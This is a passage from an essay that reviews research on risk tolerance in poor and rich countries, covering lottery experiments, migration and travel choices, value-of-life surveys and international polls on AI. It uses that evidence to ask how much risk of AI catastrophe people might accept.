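| 70% | 28 | 29.5 |
| 90% | 36 | 34.5 |
| 95% | 38 | 37.5 |

People nearly everywhere overvalue unlikely wins and undervalue near-certain ones. Americans typically become cautious once the chance of winning passes about 30%, but these villagers still preferred the gamble at 50%.

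Running lotteries is slow and expensive, so large surveys ask a question instead. The World Values Survey describes a person for whom "adventure and taking risks are important" and asks people how much they resemble that person, on a six-point scale. This may measure a taste for excitement as much as an attitude to gambles. To check the question, Bouchouicha and Vieider (2019), in *Growth, Entrepreneurship, and Risk-Tolerance*, gave both it and a paid lottery to about 450 people in the Indian state of Karnataka. The lottery offered a 50% chance of 450 rupees, an expected value of 225. People who described themselves as more adventurous valued the lottery more highly, but each extra unit of self-described tolerance added only about 8 rupees to their valuation.

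The question is therefore a weak measure of any one person's attitude to risk. It works better for national averages, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Across 23 countries, average answers correlated at about 0.4 with the results of paid lotteries.

### The risk-income paradox

Bouchouicha and Vieider then used the survey's answers from about 107,000 people in 78 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. Average risk tolerance was lower in countries with higher income per person, with a correlation of −0.34. Within both rich and poor countries, however, risk tolerance rose with household income. Bouchouicha and Vieider call this combination a risk-income paradox.

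The table uses their estimates to show how far the expected risk tolerance of four imaginary people is from the world average, in standard deviations. Two live in a country with an income of $2,000 per person and two in a country with $40,000. In each country, one has a household income one standard deviation below the national average and the other one standard deviation above it.

| | Lower income for the country | Higher income for the country |
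|---|---|---|
| Country with $2,000 per person | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Country with $40,000 per person | −0.20 | −0.06 |

On average, poorer people in poor countries are more tolerant of risk than richer people in rich countries, even though richer people are more tolerant within each country. These differences are small, however. National income accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in average risk tolerance between countries, and people in the same country differ far more than the national averages do.

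Illness is another form of hardship, and in these data people who rated their health as worse also described themselves as less willing to take risks. This held even when Bouchouicha and Vieider compared people of similar age, income and education. Very ill patients may have good reason to gamble on a cure, but they don't appear to like risk in general.

Paid experiments also find more risk tolerance in poorer countries. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) gave 2,939 students in 30 countries the same lotteries, with prizes of up to €30, adjusted for local purchasing power. Students in poorer countries were more tolerant of risk, both when they could only win and when they could only lose. The gap is modest. The estimates imply that a student in the United States would value a 50% chance of €20 at about €9.40, and a student in a country with a tenth of American income would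 value it at about €10.10.

But students in poorer countries were also more loss averse, meaning that they gave losses more weight relative to gains. Their greater boldness therefore disappears when a gamble can end in either a gain or a loss. To accept a coin toss that could cost her €10, the American student would need a possible win of about €18 and the other student about €19. A gamble on AI is more like this coin toss than like a lottery that can only pay out.

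Students are an unusual group, especially in poor countries, where they may come from the richest families. If rich people are more tolerant of risk, that alone could make students from poor countries look tolerant. The Ethiopian villagers help to rule this out, because they were more tolerant than students in most Western countries, though slightly more cautious than Ethiopian students. *Risk preferences and development revisited* (Vieider, Martinsson and colleagues, 2018) found that farmers in Vietnam were neutral towards risk on average, and so were also more tolerant than typical Western participants.

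Both rural studies also found the other half of the paradox, that risk tolerance rises with income within a country. In Vietnam, risk aversion fell as income rose but was unrelated to wealth. Subsistence farmers' incomes are hard to measure, so the Ethiopian team used two proxies: how much land a household had and its altitude, since crops grow less well higher up. Villagers with more land were more risk-tolerant, and those at higher altitudes were less so. Risk-tolerant farmers are unlikely to have chosen their altitude, but villages differ in many other ways, and Vieider and colleagues make no strong claim that income caused the difference.

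### The Global Preference Survey

The economist Ferdinand Vieider worked on all four of these studies, so data from other teams are a useful check. Bouchouicha and Vieider cite an earlier survey of students by other researchers that found the same pattern between countries. The largest independent source is the Global Preference Survey, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016). It covers 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked each person to choose between an imaginary coin toss for money and a sure sum, then raised or lowered the sure sum over five rounds to find the amount the person valued as much as the toss. They also asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Falk and colleagues combined the two measures into one score.

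The ten most risk-tolerant countries were all in the Middle East or Africa, which seems to fit the paradox. But the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe were rather cautious, although many are poorer than their western neighbours. When Falk and colleagues adjusted for continent, climate, location and language, national income was not reliably related to risk tolerance. In Bouchouicha and Vieider's data, the relation remained after similar adjustments.

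L'Haridon and Vieider suggest that a question about willingness to take risks measures more than attitudes to known odds. That is plausible, but the World Values Survey question has the same weakness and produced the opposite result. The correlation between the two surveys' rankings of countries by willingness to take risks was also only 0.30 across the 47 countries that Falk and colleagues could compare.

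Different stakes probably don't explain the disagreement either. The Global Preference Survey scaled its hypothetical sums to each country's median income, whereas l'Haridon and Vieider's prizes bought the same amount everywhere and so were worth more to poorer students. Larger stakes usually make people more careful, so this difference should have hidden the paradox.

I therefore think people in poor countries are probably more tolerant of risk, but this is not settled. Either way, nationality is a weak predictor of a person's attitude, since 91% of the variation in Falk and colleagues' measure is between people in the same country.

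### Ageing in poor countries

People usually become less willing to take risks as they get older. Researchers at the University of Basel and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined 147,118 answers from 77 countries to the World Values Survey question. They found that this decline was weaker in countries with more hardship, measured by indicators such as poverty, homicide and inequality. In Nigeria, Mali and Pakistan, for example, risk tolerance was more stable across ages and more similar between men and women. The Association for Psychological Science's *Older Adults Are Bigger Risk Takers in High-Poverty Countries* quotes one of the researchers, Rui Mata, who thinks people may have to compete harder throughout their lives where resources are scarce.

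This does not independently confirm the paradox, because the answers come from the same survey that Bouchouicha and Vieider used. It also compares people of different ages at one time, so older Nigerians may always have been more willing to take risks than older Germans. In the Global Preference Survey, risk tolerance falls with age both in the rich countries of the OECD and outside it. But grouping all non-OECD countries together could hide a weaker decline in the poorest ones.

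### Why poverty alone cannot explain the pattern

Poor people are no bolder than their richer neighbours, but most of the data suggest that people in poor countries are bolder than people in rich ones. No rule that depends only on a person's own income can produce both results. The desperation threshold does not explain them either, because it would make poorer people bolder than richer people in the poorest countries, where Bouchouicha and Vieider still found richer people to be more tolerant of risk.

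Something else about poor countries must therefore make people bolder, enough to outweigh any effect of lower incomes. It is also possible that relative income matters more than absolute income. The World Values Survey asks people which tenth of their country's income distribution they belong to, so a "rich" Ethiopian in the data may have less money than a "poor" American. Feeling better off than one's neighbours could encourage risk taking even if national prosperity discourages it.

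Risk tolerance may also affect income. People who tolerate risk are more likely to start businesses, and those whose businesses succeed may end up richer. If so, some of the difference in risk tolerance between rich and poor neighbours is a cause of their difference in income rather than a result of it.

Psychologists have also proposed that growing up poor teaches people to take risks and seize immediate rewards when they feel threatened. An experiment with 71 students supported the idea in 2011. PsyPost's *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk taking* reports that Gladstone, Lehman and Decker repeated it in 2025 with more than 1,000 American adults. Some read about violence and death and others about a person who had lost their keys, then everyone chose between gambles and sure sums. People from poorer backgrounds took only slightly more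 risk. In *How does growing poor influence financial decision making* (2025), Lehman told the University of Colorado Boulder that "when you scale up, you often see the effects shrink". The experiment varied what people read, not how much money they had, so it can't show what a change in income would do.

### Fertility, upbringing and measurement error

The economists Oded Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos proposed in 2012 that differences in family size created the gap in risk tolerance between poor and rich countries. In a poor farming economy, children cost little compared with other consumption, and risk-tolerant people had more of them. Children tend to share their parents' attitudes, whether through genes or upbringing, so risk tolerance became more common. As countries grew richer, children became relatively more expensive, and risk-tolerant people were the first to have fewer, so the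 trait became rarer. If this is right, present hardship does not make people more risk-tolerant, and a sudden rise in income would take generations to make a country more cautious.

Bouchouicha and Vieider tested this by comparing people's risk tolerance with how many children they had, and the results fit the theory well. In most rich countries, more risk-tolerant people had clearly fewer children. In poor countries such as Rwanda, Mali and India, the relation was much weaker, and in some poor regions more risk-tolerant people had more children.

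Age could produce a similar result, though. Older people have had more time to have children and are usually less tolerant of risk, so risk-tolerant people will tend to have fewer children wherever risk tolerance falls steeply with age. The Basel study suggests that it falls less steeply in poor countries. Bouchouicha and Vieider list only education and income as personal controls in this test, so age may explain part of what they found.

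Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti offer a different explanation, that parents deliberately prepare their children for the world they expect them to face. Where entrepreneurs earn much more than employees, or where work, property and health are insecure, parents have reason to raise children who can cope with risk. Bouchouicha and Vieider found little support for this, since neither the extra income of self-employed people nor past economic growth reliably predicted a country's risk tolerance. Falk and colleagues found more risk tolerance in countries with more dangers such as HIV and traffic accidents, but the link was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for geography and climate.

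Measurement error may explain why earlier researchers thought poor farmers were extremely cautious. A popular test asked people to pick one lottery from a list that ranged from very safe to risk-neutral and had no options for people who like risk, so someone who picked at random would look cautious. In the Ethiopian test, random valuations of the 50% lottery would average 20 birr, the same as a risk-neutral person's. Many answers in that test were somewhat random. About 38% of the villagers at least once put a lower value on a lottery with a better chance of winning the same prize.

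Random answers would average 20 birr whatever the odds, so they make the villagers look too bold about long shots and too cautious about near-certainties. They don't explain why the typical villager valued the 50% lottery at more than 20 birr. Such errors have probably distorted many estimates, but they seem unlikely to have produced the whole paradox.

### From a small lottery to an irreversible catastrophe

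Forty birr was worth about $6 in Ethiopia, a serious sum for villagers who mostly lived on less than $2 a day. Still, losing the lottery left them no worse off than before. Attitudes to risk can reverse as stakes rise. Vieider and colleagues cite an example from the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $10 to a sure $1, but a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million.

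People also seem to judge experimental winnings in isolation from their wealth and income. *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments* (Gu, Walker and Yoo, 2025) used data from three experiments in the Netherlands to confirm a Danish finding about wealth, and found the same for income. The pattern held at different stake sizes. If someone ignores her savings when she chooses a lottery, we can learn little from her choice about what she would do if she had to stake everything she has.

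Even if people had the same attitudes to life-and-death gambles as to small lotteries, those attitudes would matter less than what people have to lose. Suppose again that successful AI would make anyone's life worth 10 and that a catastrophe would make it worth nothing. The table combines this example with l'Haridon and Vieider's estimates for lotteries in which people can win but not lose money.

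| Value of present life | Break-even risk from expected value alone | With attitudes measured in the United States | With attitudes in a country with a tenth of US income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 59% | 67% |
| 8 | 20% | 13% | 11% |

Halving the value of the present life raises the break-even risk by more than 40 percentage points, while moving to the poorer country changes it by at most eight. The effect of attitude to risk reverses in the second row. Students in poorer countries were less sensitive to differences in probability, which made them bolder about gambles they would probably lose but slightly more cautious about gambles they would probably win. Someone who thinks AI carries a 10–20% risk of catastrophe is considering a gamble they would probably win. Loss aversion would make people in both countries more cautious than the table suggests, because they would be risking lives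 they already have.

Measured attitudes predict some everyday choices. Falk and colleagues found that people who tolerate more risk are more likely to smoke and to work for themselves. An increase of one standard deviation in risk tolerance is associated with a rise of about 2.7 percentage points in the chance of owning a business. But Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk preferences and field behavior*, still describe the relation between risk aversion and real behaviour as "often puzzling". Researchers can at least check predictions about such behaviour by observing the choices of millions of people, which they cannot do for a prediction about extinction.

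Willingness to gamble in an experiment does not always predict willingness to take risks in farming. Observers often blamed poor farmers' rejection of new crops and techniques on a dislike of risk, but the Ethiopian and Vietnamese farmers liked gambles at least as much as Western students do. Vieider and colleagues suggest that the farmers may instead be protecting their subsistence, which no lottery in the experiment could threaten. Greater enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries is therefore weak evidence that people there would accept a higher risk of catastrophe.

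## Choices that trade a risk of death for a better life

Outside the laboratory, people take risks that might kill them, such as boarding an unsafe boat to save an hour or crossing a desert to find better pay. These choices are the closest available evidence on how much risk of death people will accept for a better life, though none of them involves AI.

### Crossing to Sierra Leone's airport

A wide estuary separates Sierra Leone's international airport from the capital, Freetown. It has no bridge, and the drive around it takes over six hours, so travellers cross by boat or by air. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, asked 561 travellers how they had crossed that day and on earlier trips.

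| Transport | Fare | Total time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Up to $2 | 100 minutes | 4.43 | 57% |
| Water taxi | $35–40 | 35 minutes | 2.55 | 25% |
| Hovercraft | $35–50 | 28 minutes | 3.88 | 16% |
| Helicopter | $70–80 | 12 minutes | 18.41 | 2% |

The water taxi costs about $38 more than the ferry and saves 65 minutes. For a traveller whose time is worth $20 an hour, the time saved is worth about $22, so the water taxi costs her about $16 more overall. It also lowers her risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. If 100,000 people like her switched to the water taxi, they would give up about $1.6 million and avoid roughly two deaths, or about $870,000 for each death avoided. A traveller therefore seems to put the value of a statistical life above $870,000 if she takes the water taxi and below it if she takes the ferry.

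León and Miguel estimated the values that best fit all 1,793 trips, after allowing for what travellers thought of each option's comfort, noise and crowding. The average value was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others, who mostly came from rich countries. Both estimates are imprecise, and their margins of error overlap.

The African figure is lower, but the African travellers also earned less, about $62,000 a year compared with $99,000. Both groups valued a life at a little over nine years' income, so they should have about the same break-even risk for an AI that multiplied everyone's income by the same factor, even though the African travellers came from poorer countries.

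These travellers were not in hardship either. The Sierra Leoneans among them earned roughly 50 times their country's average income. Travellers who believed fate controlled their lives accepted somewhat more risk, while those who expected to live longer were no more careful than the rest.

A bigger problem is that many travellers misjudged the risks. About 60% thought the ferry was the safest option, although only the helicopter had a higher death rate, and 84% of ferry passengers gave safety as a reason for taking it. Someone who believes the ferry is both the cheapest and the safest option isn't trading safety for money, so we can't infer from her choice how she values her life. León and Miguel point out that leaving out first-time travellers barely changes the results, but regular travellers may have made the same mistake.

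### The backway to Europe

Irregular migrants from West Africa face far greater danger, and many of them are poor. Gambians call the route across the Sahara, Libya and the Mediterranean the "backway". In 2017, Bah and Batista surveyed 406 men aged 15 to 25 in rural Gambia for *Understanding Willingness to Migrate Illegally* (2018). Nearly half said they would take the backway given the chance.

On average, the men believed that almost half of the Gambians who took this route died on the way. Even those willing to go put the figure above 40%. A man who would truly accept a 43% risk of death has a break-even risk of at least 43%, so he must think life in Europe would be at least 1.75 times as good as his current life.

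His estimate of the danger is probably too high. Bah and Batista think the true risk is about 20%, but they add a 2.5% death rate at sea to the 15% of surveyed migrants who witnessed deaths. The second figure is not a death rate. Many deaths in the desert also go unrecorded, so nobody knows the real risk. On average, each man knew of about ten migrants who had reached Europe and about four who had died. He may have said "five in ten" partly to mean that the journey is very dangerous.

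Recorded migrant deaths between West Africa and the Canary Islands rose from 202 in 2019 to 1,172 in 2025, according to The Independent's *The most dangerous migrant routes in the world where deaths have surged*, and some boats now leave from as far south as The Gambia.

Bah and Batista had the men play 16 rounds of a migration game to see how the odds affected their decisions. In each round, a man chose whether to migrate or stay. The risk of death on the way was 0%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and the chance of legal residence in Europe ranged from 0% to 100%. At the end, he received a small payment that depended on his choices.

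| Choice over the 16 rounds | Number of men |
|---|---|
| Always migrated, even at a 50% risk of death with no chance of residence | 102 |
| Sometimes migrated | 115 |
| Never migrated, even when the journey was safe and residence certain | 189 |

The men who always chose to migrate in the game seem to have a break-even risk of at least 50%. But the stated odds made no difference to the choices of almost three-quarters of the sample. Cutting the risk of death from 50% to zero raised the share who chose to go only from 37% to 44%. The average payment was worth two days' wages, too little to make a 50% chance of death feel real. The game was probably a better measure of how much the men wanted to leave than of how much danger they would accept. A year later, Bah and Batista reached 263 of the men and found that their choices in the game did correlate with real migration and plans to migrate.

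Bah and Batista cite an earlier survey of 400 people in Dakar, Senegal, that produced similar answers. Of the 145 people who were willing to migrate illegally, 77% said they would risk their lives to do so. Half of those willing to go put their risk of dying at 25% or more. The interviewers chose neighbourhoods because many people there wanted to leave, so these figures don't describe Senegal as a whole.

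Many people who say they would make the journey never do. The young Gambians expected it to cost more than three years of their own income, so a man may be desperate enough to take the risk but too poor to pay for the trip.

### True odds and safer alternatives

If migrants overestimate the danger, accurate information could encourage more of them to leave. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Bah and Batista estimate that official figures on the risk of death would raise migration by 2.4 percentage points. Official figures on the chance of legal residence, which the men had also overestimated, would lower it by 2.1 points. These estimates come from how the men's choices changed between rounds of the game, but nobody told them which round used the official figures.

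*Informing Risky Migration* (Battiston, Corno and La Ferrara, 2024) reports an experiment that did give people such information. It involved over 7,000 secondary-school students in Conakry, Guinea's capital, who had underestimated the dangers. In some schools, students watched migrants describe the journey and saw statistics about its risks. A month later, these students rated violence, kidnapping and death at sea as more likely than other students did. After a year, their emigration rate was 51% lower than that of students in schools that had received no information.

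The effect was larger among poorer students, who were less able to afford legal migration. Hardship had not made them indifferent to danger. But only 1.6% of students in the comparison schools had left Guinea, so the difference between the groups was about 14 people if they were of equal size. Migration did not fall significantly in another group, which learned about both the risks and the job prospects in Europe. *When Risk and Rescue Matter* found that changing people's beliefs about the danger of the sea crossing did not affect their intentions to migrate irregularly from Nigeria.

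Offering people something better may work more reliably than warning them. In *Can Information and Alternatives to Irregular Migration Reduce “Backway” Migration* (2022), Bah, Batista and colleagues describe a trial with 3,641 young men in The Gambia. Some learned about the risks of the backway, some received help to move to Dakar instead, and others received vocational training. A later version of the paper reports that both the help and the training increased migration to Senegal. The training also reduced men's intentions to take the backway and the steps they took towards leaving. The trial can't show whether the training would have kept them from going, because backway migration collapsed during the trial even among men who received nothing.

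The break-even formula predicts the reduced intentions. If a man's present life is worth 4 and life in Europe would be worth 8, he should accept a risk of death of up to 50%. If training raises the value of staying at home to 5, his break-even risk falls to 38%.

### What poor households say they would pay

Most people in hardship never set out for Europe. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a broader survey, in which the research organisation IDinsight interviewed 1,820 poor adults in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. Average consumption was about $751 a year per person, adjusted for local prices.

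Interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would prevent five of those deaths. They asked each person how much they would pay for the medicine. Respondents could spread the payments over the ten years because few had much cash. Those who understood the questions well enough offered $393 on average, or about 5% of their consumption each year. Dividing $393 by 5 in 1,000 gives a value of a statistical life of about $79,000.

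That is tiny by American standards, but about 105 times what these people consumed in a year. Redfern and colleagues calculate that they valued a year of life at 3.9 to 5.3 years of consumption, close to the roughly 6 that Jones uses for Americans. Jones's logarithmic curve would predict only about 2 at this level of consumption.

Respondents may have offered more than they would really pay, since the medicine didn't exist. Their offers also didn't rise in proportion to the reduction in risk. People who were asked first about a medicine that prevented ten deaths in 1,000 offered an average of $668, while those who were asked first about one that prevented five offered $452. The estimated value of a statistical life therefore ranges from $67,000 for the first group to $90,000 for the second.

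In another exercise, people chose between two programmes for their community, one that would save an extra child's life and one that would give cash to poor households, so their answers didn't depend on what they could afford. However much cash was on offer, 38% of respondents chose to save the child. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* notes that the offers went up to $10 million and that some people may have given the answer they thought would sound virtuous. According to Redfern and colleagues, others didn't trust that the cash would be distributed or spent well. If the answers were sincere, these people would be reluctant to risk children's lives for economic growth alone, but they might gamble on an AI that could save children from disease.

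### Clean water and the ability to pay

Real behaviour can differ greatly from these answers. León and Miguel cite a 2011 study by Michael Kremer and colleagues of how much farther rural Kenyans would walk to reach a cleaner source of drinking water. From the value of the extra walking time, Kremer and colleagues estimated that families would give up less than $1,000 to prevent one child's death from diarrhoea. Parents' answers in the IDinsight survey implied a value of about $93,000 for preventing the death of a child under five.

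León and Miguel mention other research that found surprisingly low spending on preventive health in poor countries. Spending on safety depends on people's ability to pay, while accepting a risk of death requires no money, so low spending doesn't show that poor people place little value on their lives. Suppose two mothers would each accept a 1% risk of death to save a sick child, but one has $5,000 for treatment and the other has $50. Their spending could differ a hundredfold even though they would take the same risk.

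A family might be willing to pay for a mosquito net over a year but unable to pay the full price today. If it can't borrow the money, a researcher who looks only at purchases will underestimate how much it values protection. This is why the IDinsight survey allowed payment in instalments.

Lack of cash explains less about the choice of water source, because walking farther for clean water takes time rather than money. But families may not know that one source is much safer than another, or that dirty water makes their children ill. A parent who doesn't know this has no reason to walk farther, however much she loves her child. The low dollar figure also depends on the low value researchers assign to a poor person's time. An extra hour's walk every day is a real sacrifice, but it looks small when converted into money at a rural Kenyan wage.

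The true value probably lies between these estimates. The survey is a better guide to the risk worth taking, because its respondents were at least told how dangerous the disease was and given time to pay.

### Break-even risks and families left behind

The table applies Jones's formula to these values, again for a 50-fold rise in a person's own consumption. It uses income instead of consumption for the airport travellers.

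| Evidence | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's average American | 6 | 39% | 14% |
| Poor adults in Ghana and Kenya | 3.9–5.3 | 42–50% | 16–20% |
| Travellers in Sierra Leone, African and non-African | About 0.2 | About 95% | About 82% |

The survey suggests that poor people have reason to accept only slightly more risk than Americans for the same proportional gain. The figures for the travellers are hard to believe, because they imply that a well-paid European should accept near-certain death for a chance of great wealth. They are probably another sign that many travellers thought the cheap ferry was safe. The clean-water estimate would put the break-even risk above 99% under logarithmic utility, which is no more plausible.

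Like the American figure, these values come from small risks. Someone who would pay $393 to avoid a 0.5% risk of death would not necessarily accept a 40% risk for a hundred times as much. The migration studies cover risks that large, but they rely mostly on what people said they would do.

In all these cases, people chose the risk for themselves and risked only their own lives. If a migrant drowns, his family survives, and if he reaches Europe, he can send money home. Suppose a man values his present life at 4 and his family's lives at 8. If he reaches Europe, those values rise to 8 and 10. If he dies, his family will still have what it has now. Leaving aside their grief, he would break even at a 60% risk of death. If failure killed his family too, the break-even risk would fall to 33%, even though he would gain just as much from success.

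Someone who would cross the Mediterranean at a 50% risk of death might therefore refuse a much smaller risk from AI.

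## What people in poor and rich countries say about AI

In polls covering dozens of countries, people in poorer countries are usually more positive about AI than people in richer ones, which seems to support the claim that hardship makes people readier to gamble on it. Within a country, however, better-off people are usually more positive than poorer people, which the claim doesn't predict. Hardly any pollsters have asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept.

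### Differences between countries

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports the polling company's latest annual survey, which covered 23,532 adults in 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products that use AI and to think the benefits exceed the drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that excitement about AI in the previous year's poll was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their own jobs better, compared with 40% across all countries. In an earlier Ipsos poll, according to the Economics Observatory, every country with an income per person below $36,000, about the level of Malaysia or Chile, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. Most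 of the cautious countries were richer, though Singapore was rich and very optimistic.

Other pollsters found similar results. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll on whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which those in more developed countries had lower hopes for AI's effect on the economy.

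In the largest of these studies, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and that half think the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 38%.

*Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?* (Conceição, 2025) reports a United Nations Development Programme survey in which about two-thirds of people outside the most developed group of countries expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year. This finding is less relevant than it looks, because people may expect to use AI whether or not they like the idea. A clerk, for example, may expect to use it because her employer is about to install it.

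Answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. Mainly excited people were not the largest group in any country. Ipsos, by contrast, lets people say that AI makes them both excited and nervous, and many do. Brazil was among the most positive countries in the poll GZERO reported, but about half of Brazilians told Pew they were mainly concerned, roughly the same share as in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece.

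### Differences within countries

Years ago, Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reported, based on a poll in 31 countries, that people in emerging markets were enthusiastic about AI while people in high-income countries were wary. Within countries, however, trust and excitement tended to be higher among people with more income or education. In the 2026 poll, higher-income people were again the most positive and the least nervous. They also reported more benefit from AI so far. Among workers in high-income households, 70% said it had saved them time in the past year, compared with 60% in middle-income households and 54% in low-income ones.

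Gillespie and colleagues likewise found that people with higher incomes and university degrees were more likely to trust, accept and use AI. In about half of the countries in Pew's survey, less educated people were more likely than more educated people to be mainly concerned about AI. This gap could be larger or smaller than it appears, because less educated people in several of these countries were less likely to answer. In most countries, people aged 50 or over were also more likely to be mainly concerned than people under 35.

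Pew Research Center (2025) counts people in middle-income countries as more educated if they finished upper secondary school, but in high-income countries they must have studied beyond that level. The comparison therefore shows how views differ between more and less educated people within a country, but it is little help in determining how much schooling people need to feel at ease with AI.

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) does not fit this pattern. In its survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, those with more education tended to view automation more negatively. The survey asked about robots as well as AI, and it sampled workers rather than the whole population.

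| Survey | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 31–32 countries | Emerging markets more excited | Higher-income people more excited |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | 57% trust AI in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones | Higher earners and graduates trust it more |
| Pew, 25 countries | Concern highest in four rich countries and Brazil | Less educated people more concerned in about half of countries |
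| *Automation from the Worker’s Perspective*, nine countries | Not compared here | More educated workers more negative |

### What this means for the claim about hardship

The pattern has the same form as the risk-income paradox. The poorest people in India and in the United States seem to be less keen on AI than richer people in the same country, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that hardship makes people favour it.

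The claim could still be true if the condition of the country matters rather than that of the household. A well-paid Ugandan may still live with crowded schools and too few doctors, and so have more to gain from an AI tutor or diagnosis than a well-paid Dane. A 2026 survey of young adults in ten African and South Asian countries gives this some support. Stuff reports that nearly 80% of the 1,864 participants expected AI to improve education and learning, and half expected it to improve their job prospects within five years.

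But crowded schools and a shortage of doctors harm poor Ugandans more than rich ones, so shared hardship alone should still make the poor keener on AI. Limited access probably holds them back, since people have little reason to be excited about a tool they can't afford to use. In every African country in that survey except Nigeria, more than half of the young people said that the cost of mobile data limited their use of AI.

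Access also affects break-even risk, which depends on how much of the gain reaches a person. If AI has saved time for a poor woman's richer neighbours but done nothing for her, she may reasonably expect to miss out on the larger gains too. Being poor is therefore not enough to make her support AI, though she might still accept a gamble whose benefits she could count on.

Much of the enthusiasm in poor countries therefore comes from people who are doing well by local standards. The Indian and Nigerian figures mostly reflect their opinions rather than those of the world's poor.

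### Other explanations for optimism in poorer countries

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies see AI as a way to speed up economic progress. The study of 14,000 workers similarly suggests that poorer countries could use AI to modernise industries and make up for missing skills, while people in richer countries mostly worry about losing what they have. This explanation is plausible, and it could also explain the difference within countries if better-off people expect to capture more of the growth. However, the evidence is thin. People who expect AI to make their country richer will naturally say they feel positive about it, so a link between the two opinions doesn't show which produced the other.

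Singapore is rich, so income can't explain its people's enthusiasm for AI, but trust in government does. According to Stanford HAI, 81% of Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76% of Indonesians and an average of 54% across countries. Americans had the least trust, at 31%. People who think the authorities will deal with any problems have less reason to hold back their enthusiasm. But the question is about AI, so people who already like the technology may be more inclined to say they trust their government to regulate it.

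People in rich countries may be less excited about AI because they know more about its dangers, but the survey evidence is mixed. Roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, according to Futurism. Yet within many countries, people who have heard a lot are more excited. In South Korea, 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of people who had heard a little. But people can hear a lot about AI without hearing about its risks. In the survey of young Africans and South Asians, the most frequent users worried more, especially about who owns their data. Something similar may be happening in India, where the share of people who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by only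 two points.

Fear for jobs probably matters as well, because generative AI can do office and service tasks that are more common in rich countries. Stanford HAI reports that about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, whereas over 60% of people in Nigeria, India and Mexico expected it to create more than it destroys. But this explanation fits poorly with Japan and South Korea, which have plenty of office workers and where over 60% also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys. It also fits poorly with differences within the United States. In the Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work*, the most educated workers were the least worried about what AI would do to their finances, although many of them do the kind of work it can now take over.

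Age accounts for some of the gap, because poor countries have younger populations. In Britain, 46% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those under 35. If a quarter of British adults moved from the older group to the younger one, and nothing else changed, the national figure would fall by only about four points. In Greece, where the figures are 59% and 18%, it would fall by about ten. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remained after they adjusted for age and education.

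### The people whom online surveys miss

A more serious problem is that online surveys reach few poor people in poor countries. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerians in the Melbourne and KPMG survey were disproportionately urban and educated. The survey's answers also seem unrepresentative of whole countries. About 80% of respondents in emerging economies said they regularly used AI, compared with 58% in advanced ones, but measures of use across whole populations show more AI use in richer countries. Very few Indians and Kenyans told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, which is also hard to reconcile with 80% regular use.

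Because poorer people tend to be less positive about AI, leaving them out of a survey makes poor countries look more enthusiastic than they are. Suppose the survey reached only the better-off half of adults in emerging economies, and that 57% of them trust AI but only 40% of the other half do. The true figure would be about 49%, and the gap with advanced economies would shrink from 18 points to about ten. The 40% is invented, so the real distortion could be smaller or larger. Adjusting for education helps only if the few less educated people who answer online resemble those who don't.

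The missing respondents probably don't account for the whole difference between countries, because middle-class people in India and Brazil do seem more hopeful about AI than middle-class people in Canada. But testing the claim about hardship would require the views of the people who were left out.

### Support for AI and willingness to take risks

Attitude to risk is one possible explanation for both halves of the pattern, because it has the same form. Jason Jones's *Support for AI Development* (2026) offers some evidence for a link between attitudes to risk and views on AI. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University (not the economist Charles Jones), has surveyed 11 Americans a day since April 2024. He scores their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" from −3 to +3, and they rate their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

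Among 8,551 respondents, support for AI was about 0.2 points higher for each extra point of willingness to take risks. An American who rates herself at 8 would score about one point higher than one who rates herself at 3. People who were very willing to take risks tended to agree with the statement, while those who were not at all willing were undecided on average.

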